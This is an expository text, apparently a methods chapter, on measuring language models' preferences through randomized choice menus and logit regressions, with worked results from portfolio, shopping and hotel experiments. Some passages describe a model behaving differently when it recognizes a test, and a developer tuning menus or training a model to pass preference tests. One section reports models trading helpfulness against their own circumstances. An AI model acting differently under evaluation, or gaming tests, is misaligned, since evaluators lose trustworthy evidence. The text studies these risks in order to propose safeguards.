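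In the example menu, B has 7 points more return than A, and its σ² + μ² is 544 instead of 125. With a = 0.009, as estimated for Llama 3.1 8B, B is worth 7 − 0.009 × 419 = 3.2 more than A. Multiplied by κ, this gives a score difference of 0.13, so the model is almost indifferent and should pick B about 53% of the time at temperature 1. For Gemma 4, the same calculation gives a score difference of 7.9 and a probability above 99.9%. The developer can change how consistent either model is by changing the temperature. Halving it doubles the coefficients that an analyst would estimate from sampled choices, so these coefficients can't be interpreted unless the analyst also reports the temperature.

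Reading the model's scores once gives the exact log-odds for a menu. Estimating them from sampled answers with a standard error of 0.1 would take 400 answers if the model picks each option half the time, about 1,100 if it picks one option 90% of the time, and about 100,000 if it does so 99.9% of the time. Because the scores have no sampling noise, the standard errors of a regression on them show only how badly the formula fits.

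This design has practical limits. Companies often hide the scores of their best models, and Buchanan and Foster had to estimate the preferences of the five closed models in their study (two GPT-4o models, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) mostly from repeated answers. Some software also discards improbable tokens before drawing one, so the formula no longer holds. The choice also has to be a single token that the model produces without generating any reasoning first.

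If a model reasons before it answers, the analyst has to go back to counting choices, because the scores at the last step don't give the overall choice probabilities. Suppose the reasoning ends in favor of A in 70% of runs and B in the other 30%, and the final token nearly always follows the reasoning. The scores at the last step would then put nearly all the probability on one option in every run, although the model picks A only about 70% of the time. The overall probability is an average over many lines of reasoning, so it also may not follow a plain logit in the temperature.

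### What the developer's control makes easier

A developer who gives an AI system a written menu knows which options it contains, so they are much less likely to count an unavailable option as available, as the ecologist did with the fenced-off meadow. If they drew the options with a computer program, they also know the probability of drawing each one.

The developer can also separate attributes that usually occur together. Portfolios with higher returns tend to carry more risk, much as Yellowstone's roads tend to follow the valleys. Buchanan and Foster built a grid of 170 portfolios, which can form 14,365 pairs. They used an algorithm to pick 680 pairs whose differences in return and risk together gave the most information about the two coefficients. They left out pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, since choosing between those doesn't show how a model trades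 return against risk.

Supplying the alternatives also lets the developer show every menu twice, with the order reversed the second time. Suppose A's attributes make its score 1 higher than B's, and being listed first adds 2. With A first, A's score is 1 + 2 = 3 higher than B's. With B first, B's score is 2 − 1 = 1 higher than A's. Half the difference between these two gaps is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is A's advantage from its attributes alone. The position effect cancels exactly only if it is the same size in both orders. Buchanan and Foster needed this correction because six of the seven open models favored the first option when both portfolios were identical.

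Unlike a researcher tracking an elk, the developer can also ask each question in a new session, so that one choice doesn't influence the next.

### The option that nobody offers

By setting the menu, the developer also decides what the model can't choose. McFadden's positive conditioning requirement has a counterpart in inverse reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the sampled estimate of the sum over trajectories is unbiased as long as the sampler could produce every trajectory. A menu that omits an option can still give good estimates for the options it contains, but no information about the missing one.

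The most important option missing from a developer's menu is often deferring the decision. Yamin and colleagues included it, so they could estimate the model's loss from deferring relative to its losses from a false alarm and a missed illness. If both errors have a loss of 1 and deferring has a loss of 0.2, the model should defer whenever the probability of illness is between 20% and 80%. If deferring has a loss of 0.01, it should defer between 1% and 99%. In some of the medical tasks, the estimated loss from deferring was close to zero because the model deferred almost every time. If the menu had contained only the two diagnoses, the same regression would have estimated the ratio between the losses from the two errors but would not have shown that the model preferred to defer.

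A model can also decline when declining isn't one of the options, by answering with something other than the alternatives offered. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the offered letters. It may not have been refusing, since some models begin an answer with formatting characters such as asterisks. An analyst who discards these answers should report how many there were and what they contained.

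### Whoever picks the menus can pick the finding

In Buchanan and Foster's formula, a model takes the riskier of two portfolios if its risk aversion a is below a cut-off, which is the difference in return divided by the difference in σ² + μ². For the example menu, the cut-off is 7/419 = 0.0167. All twelve models had a lower a. Apart from any position effects, they should therefore all take the riskier portfolio at temperature zero, where a model always gives its highest-scoring answer.

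If Option B is instead a portfolio with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 30%, the cut-off falls to 1/811 = 0.0012, and all twelve models should take the safer portfolio. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model always accepts the risk, using menus of the first kind, or that the same model always avoids it, using menus of the second kind.

A developer can still manipulate a regression on varied menus, though less easily than a percentage. Suppose an agent ignores a risk of data loss up to 1% and strongly avoids anything higher. If the menus only contain risks below 1%, the coefficient for risk will be about zero, and a large number of menus will make that estimate look precise. If the risks range from 1% to 20%, the coefficient will be strongly negative. An honest developer could also get a misleading coefficient by choosing a range that seems natural.

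### When every choice goes the same way

Temperature zero is a poor setting for estimating a logit, though it's popular because it makes results reproducible. Suppose a model always picks the cheaper of two options, and the price difference is always one dollar. If β is the weight of a dollar saved, the likelihood of 20 such choices is 0.002 at β = 1, 0.87 at β = 5 and 0.999 at β = 10. The likelihood keeps rising as β grows, so there is no best estimate. Statisticians call this perfect separation. The software will report an error, or a huge coefficient with an even larger standard error.

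With several attributes, the choices still contain some information about the ratios between coefficients. If the formula is right, a model that takes the riskier portfolio at a cut-off of 0.0167 and the safer one at 0.0012 has a risk aversion between these two values. Menus with cut-offs in between would narrow the range. But the choices depend only on the ranking of the options, so they contain no information about the scale.

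Repeating a menu at temperature zero doesn't help, because the system should give the same answer every time, so the analyst needs different menus. An analyst who counts a hundred repetitions as independent choices will report standard errors ten times too small. Adding a prior that favors small coefficients, as Bou and colleagues do, makes the estimates finite, but with separated data the prior largely determines their size. It is better to sample at temperature 1 or read the scores.

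Separation can also occur at higher temperatures if the model's preference is strong enough. The models that almost always deferred came close to separation. Their estimated costs of deferring are near zero, but costs of 0.01 and 0.001 would fit the data almost equally well.

### Attributes that the analyst leaves out

Leaving brand out of a logit shrinks the price coefficient toward zero, even if the developer randomizes price and brand independently. Randomization keeps brand's effect from being mistaken for price's, which would normally be enough to protect the estimate from the omission.

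For example, suppose a model chooses between two options, and only one has an attribute that adds 1 to an option's log-odds. Being listed first adds 2. The developer randomizes the order but leaves position out of the regression. When the option with the attribute comes first, its log-odds are 3, and the model picks it 95% of the time. When it comes second, its log-odds are −1, and the model picks it 27% of the time. Each order occurs half the time, so the model picks it 61% of the time on average, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.45. The analyst will therefore estimate a coefficient of 0.45 instead of 1.

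A second attribute with a true coefficient of 0.5 would be estimated at 0.21. Both coefficients shrink by more than half, but the ratio between them only changes from 2 to 2.1. So omitting an attribute acts much like reducing the scale, and the model seems less consistent than it is. Two developers who test the same model may report quite different coefficients only because one varied more attributes that it left out of the regression.

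Position bias may affect some of Buchanan and Foster's results. For the closed models, they showed each menu in both orders, but their formula for the choice probability has no term for position. When the portfolios were identical, GPT-4o favored one position by odds of roughly 220 to 1. If the bias is nearly as strong for portfolios that differ, the estimates of κ for these models are too low. Buchanan and Foster believe the bias appears only when the options are nearly identical. Even if it is more widespread, the estimates of risk aversion should be less affected because they are ratios.

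Reading the scores avoids the shrinkage. The score difference is a sum, so leaving out a randomized attribute adds scatter around the regression line but doesn't change its expected slope.

### A model that recognizes the test

A language model may detect that it is being tested and choose differently than it would in ordinary use. Experimental menus are easy to recognize because they repeat the same template hundreds of times, use round numbers, and combine attributes in ways that seldom occur in practice. These same features make the menus informative for the analyst.

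The regression can't detect whether an AI model recognizes that it is being tested. That recognition is constant within each menu, like an elk's hunger or the weather, so it cancels from the likelihood. If it makes the model twice as averse to risk, the coefficient for risk doubles, and the fit may be as good as before. To estimate the difference, the analyst needs some menus that the model doesn't take for a test and has to multiply the attributes by an indicator for whether the model takes the menu for a test. Real user requests could supply such menus, although a developer can't control their attributes as well.

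An analyst who compares the model's free actions with sampled alternatives can take the actions from ordinary use and sample the alternatives afterwards. The advantage is that the analysis never becomes part of the model's input.

### Safeguards

A developer that publishes estimates of its own model's preferences should also publish the rule that produced the menus. Readers need to know the pool of options, how the program drew from it, which menus the developer excluded, and the exact prompt, temperature and model version. Buchanan and Foster provided code and fixed the random seeds for their menus, so others can repeat the experiment. A critic who has the rule can check whether the model could decline and whether the range of risks was suspiciously narrow.

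Preregistration means publishing the planned menus, attributes and analysis before collecting the data. It stops the developer from trying several regressions and reporting the most flattering one. It is a weaker safeguard here than in ecology because an elk study takes years, while a developer can privately run thousands of menus in an afternoon and then register a set it already knows will look good. One remedy is to register the rule for drawing menus instead of the menus themselves, and to draw them later with a random seed the developer can't choose, such as the result of a public lottery.

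The best protection is probably to have an outside group write the test menus. The developer estimates the coefficients from its own menus and publishes them, and the outside group then checks whether they predict the model's choices from menus the developer has never seen. In the elk example, a test on the same side of the fence couldn't expose the mistake, and testing on more menus from the same developer has the same weakness.

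The outside menus should also stay secret until the test, because a developer can train a model to show almost any coefficient on a familiar kind of menu. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk aversion of 0.0001 in one case and 0.0045 in another, and its choices closely matched both targets. They present this as a way to give investors an assistant with the right attitude to risk. A developer could use the same procedure to pass a test of risk aversion on portfolios, but passing wouldn't show how the model weighs the risk of deleting someone's files.

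## Randomized choice experiments on language models

Researchers outside the AI companies have run several experiments of this kind, mostly on shopping and hotel bookings. When the options have prices, analysts can convert the weight of any other attribute into money.

### Eight products on a page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES. In August 2025 they used it to test Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They showed the model a screenshot of eight products of the same kind, in two rows of four. They asked it to buy a good one for someone who had given no particular requirements, and to explain its reasoning before choosing.

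The researchers used eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, with eight real Amazon listings for each, and generated 500 pages per kind. On every page they shuffled the listings, varied the number of reviews, and changed the prices, usually by less than about a third. They moved each rating up or down by at most 80% of its distance from five stars, so a product with 4.5 stars could show anything from 4.1 to 4.9. One to four products got a "Sponsored" badge, one of the others got an "Overall Pick" badge, and another got a notice that only a few were left.

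The regression gives each product its own constant, which absorbs the brand, the picture, the description and anything else that stayed the same from page to page. The price coefficient therefore depends on how often the language model chooses the same product at different prices. In the table, the position coefficients are relative to the bottom row and the fourth column. The standard errors are between 0.2 and 0.3 for ratings and below 0.1 for everything else.

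| Attribute | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| First column | −0.30 | 1.12 | −0.26 |
| Second column | 0.56 | 0.02 | −0.74 |
| Third column | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| "Sponsored" badge | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| "Only a few left" notice | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| Logarithm of price | −1.62 | −1.61 | −2.19 |
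| Rating, per star | 4.91 | 8.30 | 5.39 |
| Logarithm of number of reviews | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Choice sets | 3,756 | 3,931 | 3,953 |

All three models favored products with lower prices, higher ratings, and more reviews. A 10% higher price cut a product's odds of being chosen by 14% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and by 19% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

If a model buys a product 10% of the time without the Overall Pick badge, adding the badge raises that share to 24% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Sponsored badge lowers the share from 10% to between 8% and 9%. Allouah and colleagues assigned the badges at random, so in this shop they carried no information about quality. Nothing in the models' input indicated this, and the badge may well be informative on a real site, so following it isn't necessarily a mistake.

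Dividing these effects by the price coefficient converts them into prices. For Claude Sonnet 4, exp(1.06/1.62) is 1.92, so a product with the Overall Pick badge could cost 92% more and sell equally well. The figures are 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 have almost the same price coefficient, but GPT-4.1 gives ratings more weight. An extra tenth of a star offsets a price increase of 67% for GPT-4.1 and 35% for Claude Sonnet 4. A difference in scale alone can't explain this, so the two models differ in taste.

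The regressions used an average of only 6.4 to 6.9 of the eight products per page, probably because of perfect separation. A product that a model never buys has no finite constant, so it has to be left out. The coefficients therefore describe how each model chooses among the products it sometimes buys, and can't be used to estimate how large a discount would get it to buy the others.

### Where an option is listed

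These coefficients imply that if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would buy the second one in the top row 27% of the time and the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 would buy the one at the top left 37% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash would most often buy the third one in the top row, 20% of the time. No position is best for all three models, so a shop can't correct for the bias in all of them with one page layout.

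The position effect can also change when a developer updates a model. Allouah and colleagues first tested a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. After Google replaced it with the official release, they repeated part of the experiment, varying only the products' positions. The top-row coefficient went from −0.07 to 0.59, so the odds of buying a product in the top row instead of the same product in the bottom row rose from 0.93 to 1.80. The model's most frequent choices of office lamp and toilet paper also changed.

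Estimates can change even when the model's name stays the same. Between early August and late September 2025, with the same prompt, the top-row coefficient of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.34 to 0.66, by more than five standard errors. The coefficients of the other two models hardly changed.

Telling the models to ignore position reduced their position bias only a little. The top-row coefficient fell from 1.25 to 1.04 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 1.08 to 0.98 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.66 to 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Allouah and colleagues report no significant change for the first two, although by their own figures the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 is more than three standard errors. The page layout isn't the cause of the bias, because Claude Sonnet 4 still favored the first product when they replaced the screenshot with a plain text list. Its odds of picking that product over an identical one in last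 place were 7.5 to 1.

In small models, an option's position can determine nearly every choice. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models from eight developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and many small models with public weights. The options came from 179 real hotels in New York City. Half of the 3,600 tasks offered two hotels and half offered three. Kireyev presented each task with the options in two different orders, at temperature zero.

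Five models picked whichever hotel came first almost regardless of what it offered. Llama 3.2 1B picked the first hotel 100% of the time, Mistral 7B 99.5%, Qwen3 0.6B 98.5%, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B both 88%. Kireyev excluded all five because he had decided beforehand to drop any model that picked the first hotel more than 85% or less than 15% of the time. The highest share among the remaining 23 was 81%, so a slightly different threshold would have excluded the same five.

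This check is necessary because a model that always picks the first hotel looks indifferent in the regression. When each pair is shown in both orders, the model picks each hotel once, so its coefficients come out near zero. Raising the temperature to 0.7 didn't help much, as four of the five models still picked the first hotel at least 89% of the time. Qwen3 0.6B dropped to 52%, but the hotels' attributes explained very little of its choices.

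Newer models can have the same problem. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models could supply the priorities that healthcare planners need. They told models from the Qwen3.5 family to act as a patient, a physician or an operations manager. The models chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department that differed in average waiting time and in the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. The models' choices depended largely on which plan came first. The researchers found evidence in only two of the six combinations of model and role that knowing the waiting times and opening hours improved predictions on new pairs.

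### Separating taste from scale

Among the models that did respond to the hotels, the coefficients on the logarithm of price ranged from −7.02 for GPT-5.4 to −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. A larger scale would also make GPT-5.4's price coefficient larger in magnitude, so this difference doesn't show that GPT-5.4 gives price more weight relative to other attributes.

Kireyev therefore divides the coefficient for the guest review score, on a ten-point scale, by the size of the price coefficient. Scale multiplies both, so it cancels. To express the ratio in dollars, consider a hotel at $250 a night. Adding a small amount d to the price changes its logarithm by about d/250, so the amount that offsets one review point is

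willingness to pay = (review coefficient / size of price coefficient) × $250

On one subset of the tasks, GPT-5.4 Mini had a review coefficient of 3.69 and a price coefficient of −4.34, which gives $212. GPT-5.4 Nano's coefficients were 4.74 and −2.57, which gives about $460.

Kireyev could estimate both coefficients well for 20 models. Their willingness to pay for a review point ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, a 16-fold spread with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 24. Willingness to pay can also differ widely within a model family. On the full set of pairs, it was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Choosing from the same pairs, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

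A willingness to pay as high as $1,071 is a rate that applies to small changes around a price of $250. Taken literally, the formula implies that a whole review point would offset a price increase of nearly $18,000 per night for Phi-4 Mini, although the most expensive hotel in the pool cost $1,650. The estimate is better read as evidence that price has little effect on Phi-4 Mini's choices. The spread between models also depends on how price enters the regression. It is 31-fold when the regression uses price in dollars instead of its logarithm, though the ranking of the models is almost the same.

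Kireyev compares these values with published studies of human travelers, most of which imply that a review point is worth between $0 and about $60. Even the lowest value from any model is above that range. But the human studies used different data and methods, and nobody has yet given people the same hotel tasks.

More capable models tended to have larger coefficients. Across 18 models, the correlation between a public capability index and the regression's fit was 0.63. Kireyev found no such relationship between capability and willingness to pay, and concludes that capability is related to how decisively a model chooses, not to what it chooses.

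However, leaving attributes out of a logit shrinks the other coefficients, which can make a language model look less decisive than it is. The main regression leaves out the neighborhood and the hotel chain, and some models have strong preferences about chains. GPT-5.4 favored Wyndham hotels over comparable independent ones with a coefficient of 2.17, which fell to 1.23 after Kireyev accounted for the neighborhood.

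Kireyev also tested whether coefficients estimated from pairs could predict choices from longer lists. Five models each chose from 300 new lists of five hotels, with each list shown in two orders. The models chose the hotel with the highest predicted score 42% to 52% of the time, and one of the top two 66% to 84% of the time. Random guessing would predict the choice 20% and 40% of the time, respectively. The coefficients therefore predict choices from longer lists to some extent, but guessing is an easy standard to beat. A simple rule, such as always picking the hotel with the best reviews, would be a harder standard.

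One of the five was Llama 3.1 8B, which Kireyev had excluded from the main analysis because it nearly always chose the first hotel. It still chose the first hotel 61% of the time in the longer lists, but its price coefficient was −1.81, compared with −0.55 in pairs. A model that seems to ignore the options on one kind of menu may therefore respond to them on another.

### The price of a harbor view

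The hotels in PriceBench are real, so their attributes tend to be correlated. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) avoided this by inventing the rooms. They took the attributes from a 2015 survey of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. Two views, three floors, five prices and four extras that a room either has or lacks make 480 possible rooms. They paired these at random, using each room once, and asked the models to choose between the rooms in each of the 240 pairs on behalf of a user.

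Three models gave usable estimates: Llama 3.3 70B, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a February 2026 preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reusens and colleagues also tried Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a Claude Haiku model, but left them out. Across these smaller models, the regression explained little, the first option had a strong advantage, and some price coefficients were positive, as if a higher price made a room more attractive. Leaving them out is sensible, but the published values therefore come only from models whose choices fitted the formula reasonably well.

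They standardized the attributes before fitting, so each coefficient describes a change of one standard deviation. For GPT-4o, the coefficient was 3.72 for access to the hotel's club and −3.12 for price. The standard deviation is 0.5 for club access and about HK$566 for price. Club access therefore adds 3.72/0.5 = 7.44 to a room's score, and each Hong Kong dollar added to the price subtracts 3.12/566 = 0.0055. The willingness to pay for club access is 7.44/0.0055, or about HK$1,350 a night.

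Reusens and colleagues then swapped the two rooms in every pair and repeated the experiment. The table gives the average of the two estimates in Hong Kong dollars, along with the values from the guest survey.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | 352 | 240 | 252 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,425 | 730 | 421 | 122 |
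| Smartphone for guests | 1,273 | 378 | 159 | 164 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 421 | 258 | 161 | 226 |

The models gave the view less weight than the guests did, and gave more weight to club access and a refundable booking. Some of the values are imprecise because there were only 240 pairs. For example, GPT-4o's value for the view was HK$116 in one order and HK$365 in the other.

The same calculation expresses the position effect in money. For Llama 3.3 70B, first place on the menu offset a price difference of about HK$960 in one order and HK$660 in the other, which is more than the model's estimated value for a harbor view. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, first place was worth only HK$100 to HK$150. GPT-4o was slightly more likely to pick the second room.

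### Past choices, personas and reasoning

A travel assistant would normally know something about its user, so Reusens and colleagues added examples of the user's earlier choices to the prompt. After three examples in which the user took the more expensive room, the value of club access was 6.4 times as high for Llama 3.3 70B, 8.5 times for GPT-4o and 10 times for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three examples of the user taking the cheaper room lowered most of the values. A single clear example of thrift lowered every value for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro but raised all but one for GPT-4o.

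An assistant should take its user's habits into account, so a change in the right direction is welcome. But three examples are weak evidence for multiplying someone's budget for club access by ten.

Personas had even stronger effects. When the prompt described the user as a student traveling as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room every time, and the other two models chose it in more than 95% of pairs. Reusens and colleagues could not estimate Gemini's coefficients because of this perfect separation.

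When the user was instead on a business trip and the company was paying for everything, the estimated value of club access was HK$9,746 for Llama 3.3 70B, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prices of two rooms in the experiment never differed by more than HK$1,600, so it can't show whether any of these models would really accept a price difference of HK$9,000. Willingness to pay is a ratio with the price coefficient as its denominator, so it grows without limit as that coefficient approaches zero. The estimates are best read as a sign that the models largely stopped considering the price, which the prompt gave them reason to do. When the researchers combined this persona with three examples of expensive choices, Gemini 3.1 Pro's price coefficient became positive, and the ratio could no longer be interpreted as willingness to pay.

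Kireyev tried a milder persona, a single sentence telling the model to book for a value-conscious client, and in a separate test let the models reason in writing before they answered. The table shows the willingness to pay for one review point at a price of $250. The ordinary figures differ slightly from those above because they come from a subset of the tasks.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Value-conscious client | Reasoning first |
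|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $70 | $215 | $37 |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $150 | $56 |
| Gemma3 27B | $209 | $632 | not run |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $748 | $281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | $1,063 | $147 |

The value-conscious client persona increased the willingness to pay for quality in all six models, although one might expect such a client to get cheaper rooms. Perhaps the models treated "value" as meaning quality. For Gemma2 9B, the price coefficient shrank from −5.56 to −2.01 while the review coefficient rose slightly, so the persona changed taste rather than scale.

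Reasoning before answering had the opposite effect in all five models that Kireyev tested with it. Phi-4 Mini changed the most, falling from the highest of the five to the third highest. The gap between the highest and lowest shrank from about 15-fold to about 8-fold. An estimate from one-letter answers may therefore be a poor predictor of what an agent chooses when it reasons before booking.

Stating the user's preference directly has a more predictable effect. Allouah and colleagues told the models in their shop that the user was price-sensitive and that they should ignore position. The price coefficient became about three times as large for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and nearly six times as large for GPT-4.1. The rating coefficients fell by 45% to 75%, and the Overall Pick badge no longer had a detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Much of what these experiments measure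 is therefore a default that applies when the user hasn't said what they want.

### Which tasks a model picks

At least one developer, Anthropic, also measures which tasks its own models choose, and it published results in a section of its model welfare assessment for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Task Preferences*, a short summary of that section, Anthropic had models choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 synthetic tasks. In all the models tested, the strongest predictors of choice were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was judged to be.

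Claude Mythos Preview's preferences had the highest correlation with task difficulty of any model in the comparison. It was also the first model whose preferences had a statistically significant positive correlation with agency, meaning it tended to pick complex tasks that left it room to explore on its own.

A correlation is harder to interpret than a coefficient from a randomized menu, because difficult tasks may also differ from easy ones in length, subject or other ways, and a model could be responding to any of these. Correlations also don't show how much more difficult a task would have to be before the model would pick it over a more helpful one. Anthropic could estimate this by writing several versions of each task that differ in one attribute at a time, and fitting a conditional logit with a constant for each task, as Allouah and colleagues did with products.

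Later models may choose differently. In *Fable and Mythos*, a commentary on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Mowshowitz describes choices between being more helpful to users and improving the model's own circumstances. Mythos 5 chose helpfulness more often than other recent models, and it cited the benefit to the user in 73% of its choices, compared with at most 48% for the others. Mowshowitz also points out that the choices hardly depended on how much was at stake. If so, a regression would find a coefficient near zero for the size of the benefit, and it would be misleading to speak of a trade-off between helpfulness and the model's circumstances. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the welfare assessment of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model in this line.

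### What random assignment establishes

When researchers assign an attribute at random, other differences between the options cannot explain its average effect on choices. In the ACES shop, for example, the same stapler appeared with and without the Overall Pick badge, in every position and at many prices, so the badge caused the additional purchases.

PriceBench provides weaker causal evidence about review scores than about prices. Each time a hotel appeared, Kireyev drew a new price from the range in its listings but changed its review score by at most 0.2 points. Most of the variation in scores is therefore probably between hotels, which also differ in name, chain and neighborhood. If well-reviewed hotels tend to be in places that a model favors, part of the model's apparent willingness to pay for reviews is willingness to pay for location. Reusens and colleagues' study avoids this problem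 because its rooms are invented.

Even when an attribute is randomized, its estimated value depends on how the prompt describes it. The prompt in the Hong Kong experiment explained that the club offered breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues cut this explanation and said only whether the user had access, the value of the club fell by about half in all three models. A longer description of the harbor, with famous people's boats and sunsets over the water, nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for the other two. The club coefficient is therefore the effect of that particular description, and a hotel could raise it by changing the wording without improving the club.

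The format of the menu also affects the estimates. In the ACES shop, the Overall Pick badge offset a price increase of 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 when the menu was a screenshot. The coefficients from the text-only version imply 168%. For GPT-4.1, the figure rises from 65% to 178%. Since these are ratios, a change in scale can't account for the difference.

The estimates also depend on the mix of products on the page. Allouah and colleagues ran a separate test with eight products that were identical except that one was rated a tenth of a star higher. The coefficients from the main experiment predict that the models would pick the better-rated product only 18% to 23% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 picked it 71% of the time, GPT-4.1 85% and Gemini 2.5 Flash every time. Claude Sonnet 4's rating coefficient would have to be almost six times as large as the main experiment's estimate to match its result.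 A tenth of a star is easier to overlook among eight different staplers than among eight otherwise identical ones.

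## Tests of whether other options on the menu change the estimate

Coefficients estimated from one set of menus can predict choices from another only if the odds between two options don't depend on what else is listed. Softmax guarantees this property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), only within a single prompt. Adding an option changes the prompt, so a language model computes new scores for the old options too, and the gap between those scores may change.

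*Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll whose questions researchers put to a language model. When asked how important family is, the model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Removing the answer "not at all important", which had received almost no probability, might change those figures to 75% and 15%. The odds between the two answers would then fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

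This violation is more serious than the red and blue bus example. In any random utility model with stable utilities, adding an option can't raise the probability of choosing any of the others. Here it raises the probability of "very important" from 75% to 84%, so nested logit and mixed logit couldn't reproduce the pattern either.

### Six checks on a portfolio task

Buchanan and Foster checked IIA and five other requirements of consistent choice in the twelve models they tested in June 2026. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on each requirement.

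| Requirement | What the model has to do | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters on the menu | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios the same probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favor a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Favor A over C if it favors A over B and B over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
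| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves from worse to better than another | 1.000 for all |
| IIA | Keep the same odds between A and B when a third portfolio appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

To check IIA, they took two portfolios, A and B, and added a third with a lower return and more risk than either. Adding the third portfolio shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. The score is 2/(1 + exp(D)), where D is the absolute change in the log-odds of A against B, so it is 1 when nothing changes.

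Buchanan and Foster call IIA the weakest of the six, though eleven of the twelve models score lower on reflexivity. Those lower scores hardly matter, because the model is choosing between two identical portfolios. No model passed the IIA check completely. Among the closed models, GPT-4o scored 0.301, Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.503 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.802.

These scores are hard to compare between models because D is a change in log-odds, which grows with scale. The next table converts each open model's score back into D, then divides by κ, the change in log-odds per percentage point of return. This gives the extra return that would move the model's choice as much as the irrelevant portfolio did. The IIA scores are averages over many menus, so these shifts are approximate, and the true average shifts are probably somewhat larger.

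| Model | IIA score | Shift in log-odds (D) | Scale (κ) | Equivalent change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 points |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.63 | 0.249 | 6.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.75 | 0.311 | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 0.162 | 3.0 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.098 | 3.6 points |
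| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.2 points |

Llama 3.1 8B is the most stable of these models by IIA score, and Gemma 4 is the least. Llama 3.1 8B scores high mainly because nothing on the menu, including the return, moves its choices very much. Its sensitivity to the extra portfolio, measured as an equivalent change in return, is more than twice that of Gemma 4.

For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, Buchanan and Foster had to estimate the odds from repeated answers, with 50 answers for each three-portfolio menu. Sampling noise alone would make D differ from zero, so these models' IIA scores are probably too low.

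Sensitivity to position and sensitivity to extra options don't seem closely related. Buchanan and Foster say that the IIA scores vary strongly with reflexivity, but the correlation between the two scores across all twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemma 2 9B treats identical portfolios nearly alike and still has an IIA score of 0.327, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scores 0.000 on reflexivity and 0.802 on IIA. Buchanan and Foster had already corrected the IIA scores for position, so showing each menu in several orders doesn't remove the sensitivity to extra options.

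### Why the order is steadier than the strength

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable but their strength does not. This can happen because a shift in the log-odds reverses a preference only if the shift is larger than the preference. Suppose an extra option shifts the log-odds by 1.5 towards B. If the log-odds favored A by 6, they now favor A by 4.5, and the probability of choosing A falls only from 99.8% to 98.9%. If they favored A by 0.5, they now favor B by 1, and the probability of choosing A falls from 62% to 27%.

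They found the same pattern when they swapped the positions of two portfolios shown to the seven open models. When one portfolio was better in both return and risk, the models never chose the same position before and after the swap. They chose the same position both times in 14% of pairs where they had to trade return against risk, and in 42% of pairs where the formula predicted indifference.

This is inconvenient for an analyst who can observe only choices, because menus are most informative when the chooser is nearly indifferent between the options, which is also when an irrelevant feature can most easily reverse the choice.

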